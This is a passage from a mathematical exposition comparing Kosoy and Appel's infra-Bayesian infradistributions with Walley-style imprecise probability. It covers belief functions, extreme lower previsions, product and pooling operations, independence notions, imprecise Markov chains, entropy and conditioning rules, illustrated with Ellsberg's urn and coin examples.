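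The Choquet integral of the shared lower probabilities is −2 + 2 × 2/3 + 1 × 0 = −2/3. This equals the value for the ceiling set because that set contains every distribution that dominates these lower probabilities. The ratio set's lower expectation is not additive on comonotone gambles. The gamble is a sure loss of 2 plus two bets on win-or-loss plus one bet on a win, and the two kinds of bet are comonotone. Within the ratio set, win-or-loss is least likely at (2/3, 1/3, 0), where a win has probability 2/3, and a win is least likely at (0, 0, 1), where win-or-loss is certain. The bets therefore hedge each other, and their combined lower expectation is higher than the sum of their separate lower expectations.

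The missing information can also affect learning. In a similar example, Walley supposes that a win has probability at most 1/2, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. Once we learn that the team did not lose, the lower probability of a win is 1/2. It would be 2/5 if we had kept only the lower and upper probabilities of the three results.

### Coherence without 2-monotonicity

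On three states, the lower probabilities of every credal set are 2-monotone. If one event contains the other, the condition holds trivially, and if the events are disjoint, it follows from superadditivity. The only other case is two pairs of states that share one state. Some distribution P in the set gives the shared state its lowest probability. The two pairs together cover all three states, so their probabilities under P sum to 1 plus that lowest probability. Their lower probabilities therefore sum to at most this amount, as 2-monotonicity requires.

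With four states this breaks down. Let the credal set consist of (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2) and all their mixtures. The events {1, 3} and {1, 4} have probability 1/2 under every distribution in the set. Their union {1, 3, 4} has lower probability 1/2, from the first distribution, and their intersection {1} has lower probability 0, from the second. Hence

ν({1, 3, 4}) + ν({1}) = 1/2 < 1 = ν({1, 3}) + ν({1, 4}).

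If states 1 to 4 are HH, TT, HT and TH, this is Walley's example of two fair coin tosses whose dependence is unknown, and the two events are heads on the first toss and heads on the second.

Walley uses the example to warn about the Choquet integral. The expected number of heads is exactly 1, since each toss contributes 1/2 however the tosses depend on each other. The Choquet integral of the lower probabilities is 1/2, which is the sum of the lowest possible chance of at least one head (1/2) and the lowest possible chance of two heads (0). Someone who would pay almost 1/2 for a bet on each toss but priced the number of heads at 1/2 would be incoherent. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) state in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* that the Choquet integral of a lower probability never exceeds the lower expectation over the credal set. The integral is therefore cautious, but in this example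 it is half the correct value.

The lower probabilities of events can determine the credal set even when they are not 2-monotone, as they do here. If {1, 3} and {1, 4} each have probability 1/2, then p₃ = p₄ and p₁ = p₂, so every distribution that fits is a mixture of the original two. Both of these are needed to produce the lower probabilities of 0. In the football match example, the lower probabilities were 2-monotone but fitted two different credal sets.

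The probabilities of events can determine a belief state before conditioning but not after it. Conditioning the two original distributions on at least one toss coming up heads makes HH certain under one and gives HT and TH equal chances under the other. A gamble that pays 1 on HT and loses 1 on TH has expected value 0 under both. But the updated lower probabilities also allow HH and TH to have probability 1/2 each, which gives the gamble an expected value of −1/2. An agent that stored only the probabilities of events would therefore lose information with the first observation, even if they had captured its initial belief state perfectly.

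Walley reports that most of the coherent lower probabilities he has met in applications are not 2-monotone. Destercke and Dubois defend such special classes because they are easier to elicit, compute with and explain. They concede that further processing may produce a model outside the class.

### Sharp infradistributions and belief functions

Sharp infradistributions, which take the worst payoff on a compact set C of states, are the simplest case in which the lower probabilities of events determine the whole functional. In Walley's theory the same functional is the vacuous lower prevision relative to C, which represents knowing only that the true state lies in C. On an infinite space the two theories differ slightly, because Walley allows C to be any nonempty set. Every continuous gamble has the same value whether we know only that a number lies in (0, 1] or only that it lies in [0, 1],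 but the event that the number is positive has lower probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Return to finitely many states. Under a sharp infradistribution, an event has lower probability 1 if it contains all of C, and 0 otherwise. Mixing several of them, with a weight m(C) for each set C and the weights summing to 1, gives

h(f) = Σ m(C) min { f(x) : x in C }

ν(A) = Σ m(C), summed over the sets C that lie inside A.

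A capacity of the second form is called a belief function. Belief functions are central to Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence, which has its own conditioning rule. The weights describe a two-stage process in which chance selects a set and the state can then be any element of it. Destercke and Dubois illustrate this with an unreliable watch. If the watch works with probability 0.9 and shows three o'clock, the set containing only three o'clock has weight 0.9, and the set of all possible times has weight 0.1. Similarly, in an opinion poll where undecided voters name several candidates, m(C) is the share of voters who name exactly the candidates in C.

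The urn also gives a belief function. Its formula, f(red)/3 + (2/3) min { f(black), f(yellow) }, puts weight 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. The ceiling set from the football match gives one too, with weight 2/3 on {win, loss} and 1/3 on the set of all three results.

Given a capacity, one can recover the weights by starting with the smallest events and working up:

m(E) = ν(E) − Σ m(C), summed over the sets C strictly inside E.

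These weights always exist and always sum to 1, but some may be negative. They are all nonnegative exactly when the capacity is completely monotone. So a crisp infradistribution is a mixture of sharp ones exactly when it is the lower expectation of a belief function, and that mixture is unique.

A 2-monotone capacity need not come from a mixture of sharp infradistributions. Suppose there are three states, and all one knows is that none has probability above 1/2. Each single state then has lower probability 0, each pair has lower probability 1/2, and the lower expectation of a gamble is the average of its two lowest payoffs. The capacity is 2-monotone, as every coherent lower probability on three states is. But each pair has weight 1/2, so the whole space has weight 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, and a mixture cannot have negative weights.

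### Extreme points beyond the sharp ones

No sharp infradistribution is a mixture of different crisp ones, by the earlier argument, so every sharp infradistribution is an extreme point of the set of crisp infradistributions. Kosoy and Appel thought there were almost certainly other extreme points. Maaß had already given an example in 2003, the capacity just described, which assigns lower probability 1/2 to each pair of the three states.

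Maaß shows that it is extreme among coherent lower probabilities, and a similar argument covers crisp infradistributions. Suppose its lower expectation h is a mixture, with positive weights, of crisp h₁ and h₂. Single states have lower probability 0 under h, so they also have lower probability 0 under h₁ and h₂. By 2-monotonicity, the lower probabilities of any two pairs sum to at most 1 under h₁ and h₂. They sum to exactly 1 under h, so they must also sum to exactly 1 under h₁ and h₂. Since this holds for any two of the three pairs, each pair has lower probability 1/2 under both h₁ and h₂. The credal sets of h₁ and h₂ therefore lie inside that of h, so h₁ ≥ h and h₂ ≥ h. Since h is a mixture of the two, both equal h.

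A geometric description yields many more examples. Mixing two crisp infradistributions with weights q and 1 − q produces the credal set of all distributions qP + (1 − q)Q, with P from the first credal set and Q from the second. This combination is called a Minkowski sum, and *Extreme lower previsions* (De Bock and De Cooman, 2014) studies extreme lower previsions through decompositions of this kind.

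First, suppose the lower probabilities of the states sum to s > 0. If s < 1, the belief state is a mixture of a single distribution proportional to the lower probabilities, with weight s, and a remainder that gives every state lower probability 0, so it isn't extreme. If s = 1, the belief state is a single distribution, which is extreme only if it is certain of one state. So every extreme crisp infradistribution either is certain of one state or gives every state lower probability 0. *Characterizing the Set of Coherent Lower Previsions* (Quaeghebeur, 2012) contains a corresponding result for finite collections of gambles.

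Now suppose every state has lower probability 0. Any components must also give every state lower probability 0. If the credal set can be written as a sum only of shifted and rescaled copies of itself, the zeros rule out a shift and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 rules out a change of size, so the components are all the same and the belief state is extreme. If the set can be written as a sum of different shapes, the belief state is not extreme. In the plane, the only convex shapes that cannot be written as a sum of different shapes are points, line segments and triangles. The distributions on three states form a triangle, so the extreme crisp infradistributions on three states are the three certainties, the full triangle (complete ignorance), and every segment or smaller triangle that touches all three sides.

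The ratio set is one of these triangles, and replacing its factor of 2 with any other positive number gives another, so there are infinitely many. The ceiling set has four corners and is a mixture of two sharp infradistributions, so an extreme belief state and a mixture can have the same lower probability for every event. With four states, the two tosses with unknown dependence give an extreme belief state that is neither sharp nor 2-monotone. It is extreme because its credal set is a segment and every outcome has lower probability 0.

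Whether a capacity is extreme depends on which capacities one allows in the mixtures. Among belief functions, only the sharp ones are extreme. *Core-based criterion for extreme supermodular functions* (2014) gives a capacity that is extreme among the 2-monotone ones but not among all coherent lower probabilities.

Quaeghebeur shows how to compute the extreme coherent lower previsions when the collection of gambles is finite. Coherence then reduces to finitely many linear inequalities, which define a polytope whose corners are the extreme previsions. For bets on events with three states there are eight corners, the seven vacuous previsions and Maaß's example. Still with three states, but with gambles whose payoffs are multiples of 1/k with minimum 0 and maximum 1, Quaeghebeur found (3k + 1)(3k² − 4k + 3) corners for k up to six, which is 49 for k = 2 and 1,653 for k = 6. He considers the computation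 too demanding for most real problems.

Maaß proves that every coherent lower prevision is an average of extreme ones, but the average need not be unique. Suppose each pair of three states has lower probability 1/3 and each single state has 0, and take the lower expectation to be the Choquet integral. Mixing the three sharp infradistributions on pairs equally gives this lower expectation, and so does giving weight 2/3 to Maaß's example and 1/3 to complete ignorance. If a gamble's payoffs are a ≤ b ≤ c, both mixtures value it at (2a + b)/3. The belief state therefore does not in general determine the weights in such a mixture, even when every lower expectation is known.

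## Operations on beliefs and their counterparts

Kosoy and Appel define operations that build new infradistributions from existing ones. When the inputs are crisp, each of the main operations has a counterpart in imprecise probability, and most of these counterparts are forms of natural extension. Below, h₁ and h₂ are crisp infradistributions with credal sets C₁ and C₂, and state spaces are finite unless stated otherwise.

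### Pooling two opinions

Suppose two advisers hold the beliefs h₁ and h₂, and a listener is sure that one of them is right but does not know which. The infimum of the two beliefs gives each gamble the lower of its two values:

inf(h₁, h₂)(f) = min { h₁(f), h₂(f) }.

The infimum of two infradistributions with credal sets C₁ and C₂ has the closed convex hull of C₁ ∪ C₂ as its credal set. In imprecise probability this operation is the lower envelope, and Miranda notes that lower envelopes of coherent lower previsions are always coherent. The two operations match exactly for two beliefs. For an infinite family on a non-compact space, the infimum is an infradistribution only if the members also share compact almost-supports. On the natural numbers, for example, the point masses at 0, 1, 2 and so on share none. Their infimum is inf f, the vacuous prevision, which is coherent but not an infradistribution.

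A listener who trusts both advisers needs the supremum instead, whose credal set is the intersection of C₁ and C₂. Taking the higher of the two values for each gamble would not be enough. Suppose one adviser knows only that a red ball has probability at least 1/3, and the other knows only that a black ball has probability at least 1/4. They value a bet on red-or-black at 1/3 and 1/4, but their combined information makes it worth 7/12. Kosoy and Appel's formula allows for such combinations:

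sup(h₁, h₂)(f) = sup { p h₁(f₁) + (1 − p) h₂(f₂) : p f₁ + (1 − p) f₂ ≤ f }.

Crisp beliefs are homogeneous, so the weights p and 1 − p can move inside h₁ and h₂, which leaves

sup(h₁, h₂)(f) = sup { h₁(u) + h₂(v) : u + v ≤ f }.

In the example, u is the bet on red and v is the bet on black. The combined lower prevision is the natural extension of the prices max { h₁(f), h₂(f) }. Any package of gambles at those prices splits into gambles priced by the first adviser and gambles priced by the second. By superadditivity, each adviser values their whole share at least as highly as the sum of its parts.

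The supremum does not exist if C₁ and C₂ are disjoint. Suppose one adviser puts the probability of heads at 0.3 or less and the other puts it at 0.6 or more. A listener who trusts both would buy a bet on heads for 0.6, based on the second adviser's estimate, and sell it for 0.3, based on the first's, losing 0.3 however the coin lands. Repeating the trade makes the formula infinite for every gamble, just as natural extension is infinite for prices that incur a sure loss. An infinite family has a supremum whenever each of its finite subfamilies does. The same is true of Walley's version, because a sure loss involves only finitely many gambles.

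If the listener instead thinks the first adviser is right with probability q, the appropriate belief is the mixture q h₁(f) + (1 − q) h₂(f). Its credal set is the Minkowski sum described earlier. Mixtures of coherent lower previsions are coherent, so this match is exact too.

### Changing the state space

Let g be a function from X to another space Y. The pushforward of a belief h about x is the belief about g(x) that gives a gamble f on Y the value

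h(f ∘ g),

where f ∘ g is the gamble on X that pays f(g(x)). Its credal set contains the distribution of g(x) under each member of C. If x is a pair and g keeps only one coordinate, the pushforward is what Walley calls a marginal. The match is exact for continuous g, which is the only kind that infradistributions allow, since f ∘ g must be continuous.

The pullback goes the other way. It starts from a belief h about g(x) and gives the least informative belief about x that agrees with it:

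sup { h(f′) : f′ ∘ g ≤ f }.

The pullback is the natural extension from the gambles whose payoffs depend only on g(x). For example, let g map each ball's colour to "red" or "not red", and let h give red the probability 1/3. The best f′ pays f(red) on red and the smaller of f(black) and f(yellow) otherwise, so the pullback is the belief state of Ellsberg's urn. Pushing it forward again returns h. Pushing forward first and then pulling back can lose information. The uniform distribution over the three colours has h as its pushforward, but pulling h back gives the belief state of the urn.

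Kosoy and Appel define the pullback only if every distribution in h's credal set is confined to values that g can take. Natural extension needs only one such distribution and discards any that are not confined in this way, so it exists in more cases. The two are equal whenever the pullback exists, but if natural extension discards any distributions, the pushforward of its result is not h. If X is not compact, the pullback also requires g to be a proper map, meaning that the preimage of every compact set is compact. Otherwise, knowing g(x) exactly could leave complete ignorance over an unbounded set of states, which the compact almost-support condition excludes.

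### Adding a second variable

To extend a belief about x to a belief about x and y, one can specify a belief K(x) about y for each value of x. Kosoy and Appel call K an infrakernel, and combine it with h in the semidirect product:

(h ⋉ K)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(f(x, ·))).

The inner step calculates the lower expectation of f over y for each x. The outer step treats the results as a gamble on x.

In one of Miranda's examples, a first urn contains one green and one red ball. If the ball drawn from it is green, the next draw is from an urn with two green balls, one red ball and two of unknown colour. If it is red, the next draw is from an urn with one green ball, two red balls and two of unknown colour. A bet that the second ball is green has lower expectation 2/5 in the first case and 1/5 in the second, which average to 3/10.

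Walley's marginal extension has the same formula as the semidirect product. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* describes it as a generalization of the law of total expectation, and as the least committal coherent lower prevision with the given marginal and conditional beliefs. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* proves the corresponding result for three variables, and *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) credits Miranda and De Cooman with a version for any finite number of variables. Kosoy and Appel also construct semidirect products of infinitely many crisp kernels. They make the gamble depend on only the first n variables by assuming the worst values for the rest, then let n grow.

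The credal set of h ⋉ K contains every joint distribution built by choosing a distribution for x from C and then, separately for each x, a distribution for y from K(x). *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (da Rocha and Cozman, 2002) shows that with two binary variables and two extreme values for each of the three probabilities involved, separate choices give eight joint distributions, whereas linked choices may give only two.

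Some joint beliefs are not semidirect products. In Walley's example of two fair tosses whose dependence is unknown, the first toss is fair, and either result leaves the probability of heads on the second anywhere from 0 to 1. Recombining the belief about the first toss with these conditional beliefs allows the second toss to be tails every time, so its lower probability of heads falls from 1/2 to 0. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider call a set rectangular if such recombination leaves it unchanged. In Kosoy and Appel's framework, likewise, not every infradistribution over pairs can be split into an h and a K.

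If x has infinitely many values, the two theories impose different conditions. An infrakernel must be continuous, which rules out a K that is certain of heads for x ≤ 1/2 and certain of tails for x > 1/2. Walley allows such a K but needs an extra axiom, conglomerability, which requires that someone who would accept a gamble after learning x, whatever its value, should also accept it beforehand. If x has finitely many values, this follows from adding the gambles up.

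### The direct product and the free product

The direct product is the special case in which K(x) is the same belief h₂ for every x:

(h₁ × h₂)(f) = h₁(x ↦ h₂(f(x, ·))).

"Murphy" has the same options for y whatever x is, but may choose among them based on x. In Miranda's example, suppose both of the later urns contain two green balls, one red ball and two of unknown colour. The second ball is green with probability at least 2/5, whatever the colour of the first. But the unknown balls could all be red in one urn and all green in the other, so a green second ball is evidence about the first draw, and the probability that the first ball was green can then be anything from 1/3 to 2/3.

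Walley calls this one-way relation epistemic irrelevance. The variable x is epistemically irrelevant to y if learning x does not change the lower expectation of any gamble on y. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* shows that the marginal extension is the smallest coherent lower prevision with given marginals and this property, so it is an exact counterpart of the direct product. For a sequence of variables, the condition is called forward irrelevance, because the past is irrelevant to the future but not necessarily the other way round.

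The order of the variables matters. Let x be a fair coin with values 0 and 1, let y be a bit about which nothing is known, and consider a bet that pays 1 if x = y.

- If x comes first, y may be certain to differ from x, whichever value x has. The inner lower expectation is 0 both times, so the bet is worth 0.
- If y comes first, x equals y with probability 1/2, whichever value y has. The inner lower expectation is 1/2 both times, so the bet is worth 1/2.

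The direct product is therefore not commutative, although it is associative, so the grouping of three or more variables makes no difference.

The free product assumes nothing about how x and y are related. Kosoy and Appel define it as the supremum of two pullbacks, one from each variable. For crisp beliefs,

(h₁ ∗ h₂)(f) = sup { h₁(u) + h₂(v) : u(x) + v(y) ≤ f(x, y) for all x and y }.

The natural extension of the two marginals has a credal set that contains every joint distribution whose marginals lie in C₁ and C₂. Cozman notes in *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* that surveys of independence also list this set, though it involves no judgement of independence.

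For two fair coins, a bet that they match has value 1/2 under the direct product, whichever coin comes first, because the only joint distribution it allows makes the coins independent. Under the free product the bet has value 0, because the coins might always differ. The free product of two fair coins is Walley's belief state for two tosses with unknown dependence.

| Operation | Value of f for crisp beliefs | Counterpart | Match |
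|---|---|---|---|
| Infimum | min { h₁(f), h₂(f) } | Lower envelope | Exact for two; infinite families may need shared compact almost-supports |
| Supremum | sup { h₁(u) + h₂(v) : u + v ≤ f } | Natural extension of the higher prices | Exact; both fail if the credal sets are disjoint |
| Mixture | q h₁(f) + (1 − q) h₂(f) | Convex combination | Exact |
| Pushforward | h(f ∘ g) | Marginal, if g drops a coordinate | Exact for continuous g |
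| Pullback | sup { h(f′) : f′ ∘ g ≤ f } | Natural extension from gambles on g(x) | Exact where the pullback exists |
| Semidirect product | h(x ↦ K(x)(f(x, ·))) | Marginal extension | Exact for finitely many x; otherwise K must be continuous |
| Direct product | h₁(x ↦ h₂(f(x, ·))) | Smallest product with forward irrelevance | Exact |
| Free product | sup { h₁(u) + h₂(v) : u(x) + v(y) ≤ f(x, y) } | Natural extension of two marginals | Exact |

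### Two kinds of independence

Imprecise probability has symmetric notions of independence that the infra-Bayesian posts do not construct. Two variables are epistemically independent if each is epistemically irrelevant to the other. The independent natural extension is the smallest belief state with given marginals under which the variables are epistemically independent. Strong independence instead takes the convex hull of all ordinary products of a distribution in C₁ with a distribution in C₂.

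Both can nevertheless be constructed with the operations above. A joint belief makes each variable irrelevant to the other if its values are at least as high as those of both direct products, so the independent natural extension is the supremum of the x-first and y-first products. The strong version is the infimum of all the ordinary products. The table gives the value of the bet that x and y are equal. In the last column, each variable has a probability between 2/5 and 1/2 of being 0, a case Cozman takes from Walley.

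| Joint belief | Two fair coins | Fair coin x, unknown bit y | Both probabilities in [2/5, 1/2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct product, x first | 1/2 | 0 | 9/20 |
| Direct product, y first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 9/20 |
| Epistemic independence | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/11 |
| Strong independence | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the last column, the credal set for epistemic independence has six corners, four of which are product distributions. One of the other two gives probability 2/11 to both variables being 0 and 3/11 to each other outcome. Under this distribution, y is 0 with probability 2/5 if x is 0 and 1/2 if x is 1, and the same holds with x and y exchanged. The variables are therefore dependent, but their conditional probabilities stay within the permitted range. The probability that they are equal is 5/11, which is lower than under any product distribution in the set.

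Each notion has drawbacks. Epistemic independence does not obey all the rules of ordinary independence. Under one such rule, contraction, if X is independent of Y, and is independent of W once Y is known, then X is independent of Y and W together. Cozman reports that epistemic independence can violate contraction even when all probabilities are positive. Learning more about the probabilities can also destroy epistemic independence. Suppose someone in the last example learns that y is 0 with probability exactly 4/9 and discards every joint distribution that gives a different probability. Under some of the remaining distributions, y is less likely to be 0 when x is 1, so x is no longer irrelevant to y.

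Strong independence obeys contraction but is harder to justify from prices alone. Unless we assume a true distribution, it is less clear why a person should begin with products and then add mixtures that are not products. Strong independence is also harder to compute with, because products of unknown distributions lead to non-linear optimization, whereas a direct product needs one small minimization for each x and one more at the end. Da Rocha and Cozman prove that computing bounds on conditional probabilities under strong independence is NP-hard even in polytrees, which are networks of variables with no loops and are easy cases for ordinary probability.

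Another reason to prefer the direct product applies to infra-Bayesian hypotheses. Such a hypothesis leaves part of the world's behaviour unspecified, and that part can depend on what has already happened, which strong independence would rule out.

### Markov chains

A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An infra-Markov chain replaces these probabilities with a crisp infrakernel K from the state space to itself. If h is the belief about the current state, the belief about the next state gives f the value

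h(x ↦ K(x)(f)),

which is the semidirect product with the old state dropped. Kosoy and Appel also use this operation for a prior whose weights are uncertain, with x as the hypothesis and K(x) as its prediction.

They prove that the chain has exactly one crisp belief that a further step leaves unchanged, and that every crisp starting belief converges to it, if two conditions hold. The distance between any two states must be at most 1, and there must be a constant c < 1 such that, for any two states, the credal sets of their successors are at most c times as far apart as the states themselves. The distance between two credal sets is the greatest distance from a member of either set to the nearest member of the other.

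Škulj (2025), in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains*, has a two-state example that shows how this works. One transition matrix gives probability 0.2 to staying in state 1 and 0.7 to moving from state 2 to state 1. A second matrix gives 0.6 and 0.5. As an infrakernel, this allows anything from 0.2 to 0.6 after state 1, and anything from 0.5 to 0.7 after state 2. The lower ends of these ranges are 0.3 apart and the upper ends 0.1 apart, so the theorem applies with c = 0.3. If the probability of state 1 currently lies between a and b, then after one step it lies between

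0.5 − 0.3b and 0.7 − 0.1a.

If we start from complete ignorance, the range is [0.2, 0.7] after one step, [0.29, 0.68] after two and [0.296, 0.671] after three. It converges to [29/97, 65/97], or about [0.299, 0.670].

Škulj's interval is narrower, about [0.422, 0.556], because his set contains only those two matrices. The transition probabilities from states 1 and 2 must come from the same matrix at each step, while an infrakernel lets them vary separately.

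The meaning of a set of transition matrices also matters. Škulj distinguishes three interpretations:

- In sensitivity analysis, one unknown matrix governs every step.
- Under strong independence, the matrix can change from step to step but cannot depend on states before the current one.
- Under epistemic irrelevance, it can depend on the whole history.

Repeated semidirect products correspond to the last of these. If the numbers for the two states vary separately but one unknown matrix applies at every step, the long-run range in the example is only [0.385, 0.636]. An adversary who can switch matrices can get outside this range by pushing the probability up at one step to push it down further at the next.

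Researchers in imprecise probability had already proved results of this kind for finitely many states. Škulj cites a proof that a stationary credal set always exists under the second and third interpretations, and that it is unique if every matrix in the set is regular (some power of it has only positive entries). He also cites a weaker condition for uniqueness. Kosoy and Appel's condition covers some cases in which not every matrix is regular. For example, if nothing is known about the next state, all the successor sets are identical and c is 0, but the set includes a matrix under which the state never changes, which is not regular.

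Their theorem also covers infinite state spaces. Suppose a counter returns to 0 at each step with a probability between 1/2 and 3/4, and otherwise rises by 1. If any two distinct numbers are at distance 1, their successor sets are at most 1/2 apart, because every allowed reset probability sends at least half of the mass to 0 from either number. In the unique stationary belief, the probability that the counter is at k or above is between (1/4)^k and (1/2)^k.

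The direction of time matters in these models, as the order of variables does in the direct product. Škulj shows that reversing an imprecise Markov chain generally gives a process that no set of initial distributions and transition matrices can describe. He instead represents the chain by a set of joint distributions for two consecutive states, which can be reversed by swapping the coordinates.

### Entropy

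The entropy of a distribution P is H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x). It measures the expected length of a message that reports the state, using the best code for P. Kosoy and Appel define an entropy for infradistributions on finite spaces, and for a crisp one it reduces to the highest entropy in the credal set:

H(h) = max { H(P) : P in C }.

H(h) is also the value of a game. The agent picks a code suited to a distribution q, which gives state x a message of length −ln q(x). Murphy then picks P from C to maximize the expected message length. H(h) is the shortest expected length the agent can guarantee.

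This quantity is exactly what is called upper entropy in imprecise probability. The infra-Bayesian definition only measures the set. The physicist E. T. Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy also uses this quantity, but it replaces the set with the distribution that has the highest entropy, which becomes the belief state. On Ellsberg's urn that distribution is uniform, and adopting it would raise the price of a bet on black from 0 to 1/3.

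Entropy does not distinguish ignorance from known randomness. A fair coin and a coin of unknown bias both have entropy ln 2. It also does not distinguish the direct product from the free product. Kosoy and Appel prove that the entropy of a direct product of crisp beliefs is the sum of the two entropies, which they find surprising because the order of the product matters. This holds because the entropy of a joint distribution is at most the sum of its marginals' entropies, with equality when the variables are independent. The direct product contains the independent combination of the two distributions with the highest entropy, and so does the free product. Two fair coins therefore have entropy 2 ln 2 under both, although the bet that they land the same way is worth 1/2 under the direct product and 0 under the free product.

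For other infradistributions, entropy is the highest value of λH(P) over the minimal points with λ + b = 1, and the remaining minimal points don't affect it. Appel therefore suspects that entropy will be useful only for cohomogeneous infradistributions, whose minimal points all satisfy that equation.

### Beyond crisp sets

The infimum or a mixture of two infradistributions is always an infradistribution, and so is a pushforward of one, whether or not they are crisp. Dropping y from the semidirect product h ⋉ K gives back h if every K(x) is C-additive, because K(x) then leaves constants unchanged. For the same reason, a direct or free product gives back both of its original beliefs if both are C-additive. Without C-additivity, h ⋉ K may not give back h. Suppose h is crisp, K(x) gives every gamble g on y the value min { E(g), 1 }, and f pays 2 whatever x and y are. Then K(x) values f at 1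 for every x, so h ⋉ K values a sure payment of 2 at 1, while h values it at 2. Kosoy and Appel also assume C-additivity for infinite semidirect products, though they do not know whether it is necessary.

A free product may not exist. Each pair in it has a total mass and a constant, and both of its marginals have the same total mass and constant. In the normalized casino example, a pair has constant 0 only if its total mass is 4/3, while every pair for an ordinary fair coin has total mass 1. No pair with constant 0 can meet both conditions, so the combination fails normalization. This problem does not arise if each belief is homogeneous or 1-Lipschitz, because each then has a pair with total mass 1 and constant 0.

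The link between buying and selling prices also weakens. Kosoy and Appel define ultradistributions, which take the best case instead of the worst, but they had no application in mind. An ultradistribution is a set of pairs (m, b) with b ≤ 0, and it assigns to f the largest value of m(f) + b. For a crisp h, the conjugate upper prevision U(f) = −h(−f) is an ultradistribution with the same credal set.

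The same formula applied to any other infradistribution still gives a monotone, convex functional with U(0) = 0. But U(1) = −h(−1), so U is normalized only if h(−1) = −1. The homogeneous example min { E(f), 2E(f) } counts losses double, so h(−1) = −2 and U(1) = 2. Dividing U by 2 would normalize it but put it on a different scale from h.

Every 1-Lipschitz infradistribution satisfies h(−1) = −1. By normalization, it contains a pair with total mass 1 and constant 0, which assigns −1 to a sure loss of 1. No pair with total mass at most 1 can assign it a lower value. Conjugacy therefore gives a normalized upper value for C-additive and cohomogeneous infradistributions, including those that are not crisp.

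## Conditioning on an observation

Suppose someone draws a ball from the urn and announces that it is not yellow. An agent with a single distribution applies Bayes' rule, dropping the states that the announcement rules out and rescaling the other probabilities to sum to 1. Several rules for sets of distributions reduce to Bayes' rule when the set has one member, but they can lead to different choices between betting on red and betting on black. Walley's rule conditions every distribution in the set. Kosoy and Appel's rule also depends on what the agent would have received if the ball had been yellow.

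### The generalized Bayes rule

Let B be the event that the person observes. Before the observation, they can already agree to buy a gamble f for a price μ on the understanding that the deal lapses if B does not happen. Such a deal pays f − μ on B and 0 elsewhere. The conditional lower prevision L(f | B) is the highest price they would accept on these terms, and Walley's updating principle requires them to pay the same price for f once they have learned B and nothing more. If B has positive lower probability, coherence leaves only one such price, as Miranda explains. It is the number μ that solves

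L(1_B (f − μ)) = 0,

where 1_B equals 1 on B and 0 elsewhere. This is the generalized Bayes rule. The solution is unique because raising μ by δ lowers the left side by at least δ times the lower probability of B.

In terms of the credal set C, the left side is the smallest value of P(B) × (E_P(f | B) − μ) over the distributions P in C. It equals 0 exactly when μ is the lowest conditional expected value of f. The rule therefore amounts to conditioning every member of C by Bayes' rule and taking the lowest resulting expected value of f. If C has one member, this is ordinary conditioning.

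In the urn example, "not yellow" has probability 1/3 + p. Conditioning on it gives red probability (1/3)/(1/3 + p), which falls from 1 to 1/3 as p rises from 0 to 2/3, and gives black the remaining probability. Taking the minimum over p, a bet on red is then worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0.

Now suppose the agent chooses between red and black after the announcement, and a yellow ball pays 1 whatever the agent would have chosen. Before the draw, choosing black amounts to a bet on black-or-yellow, with lower expectation 2/3, and choosing red amounts to a bet on red-or-yellow, with lower expectation 1/3. A maximin agent therefore plans to choose black. Under the generalized Bayes rule, red has lower expectation 1/3 after the announcement and black has 0, so the agent switches to red, even though its plan already allowed for this announcement. If yellow pays 0 instead, the agent plans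 to choose red and does so, because the lower expectations are 1/3 for red and 0 for black both before and after the announcement.

Dynamic consistency requires an agent to keep such plans after the observation. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use a similar urn to show that every updating rule then available for maximin preferences reverses the plan in at least one of the two cases.

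The reversal occurs because conditioning removes a hedge. When yellow pays 1, adding a bet on black makes the expected payoff independent of p. After conditioning, yellow no longer counts, so the bet on black is evaluated at the worst value of p.

### The update with an off-event payoff

Let g be the off-event payoff, and write ⟨f, g⟩ for the gamble that pays f on B and g elsewhere. Kosoy and Appel define the updated functional as

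h(f | B, g) = (h⟨f, g⟩ − h⟨0, g⟩) / (h⟨1, g⟩ − h⟨0, g⟩).

The subtraction and division are the usual normalization. If the denominator is positive, they don't change the order of the gambles, so the updated functional ranks gambles on B exactly as h ranked the corresponding plans before the observation.

The same update sends each pair (m, b) to

(m_B, b + m(⟨0, g⟩) − h⟨0, g⟩) / (h⟨1, g⟩ − h⟨0, g⟩),

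where m_B is the part of m that lies on B. The expected payoff from the states now ruled out moves into the constant. For a single distribution P, that expected payoff is also h⟨0, g⟩, so the constant comes out as 0, the denominator is P(B), and the result is Bayes' rule for every g. With several distributions the expected payoff can differ from one to the next, and subtracting a single number no longer removes it.

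If a yellow ball pays t, the value of a plan on the urn is

h⟨f, t⟩ = f(red)/3 + (2/3) min { f(black), t }.

The table compares the bets on red and black for three values of t. Each pair in the last column has the form (mass on red, mass on black; constant).

| Yellow pays | Plans: red, black | Generalized Bayes rule: red, black | Update with g = t: red, black | Updated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
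| 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1, 0 | (1, 3p; 0) |
| 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | (1/2, 3p/2; 1/2 − 3p/4) |
| 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 2/3 | (1/3, p; 2/3 − p) |

The update keeps the planned ranking in every row, including the tie at t = 1/2. The generalized Bayes rule gives the same values in all three rows.

The urn's belief state was crisp, but none of the updated belief states is. With g = 0, the total mass ranges from 1 to 3 and the functional is f(red) + 2 min { f(black), 0 }, so a loss of 1 on black lowers the value by 2. This functional is homogeneous. With g = 1, the total mass ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the functional is f(red)/3 + (2/3) min { f(black), 1 }, which is cohomogeneous. Raising the payoff on black above 1 adds nothing to its value.

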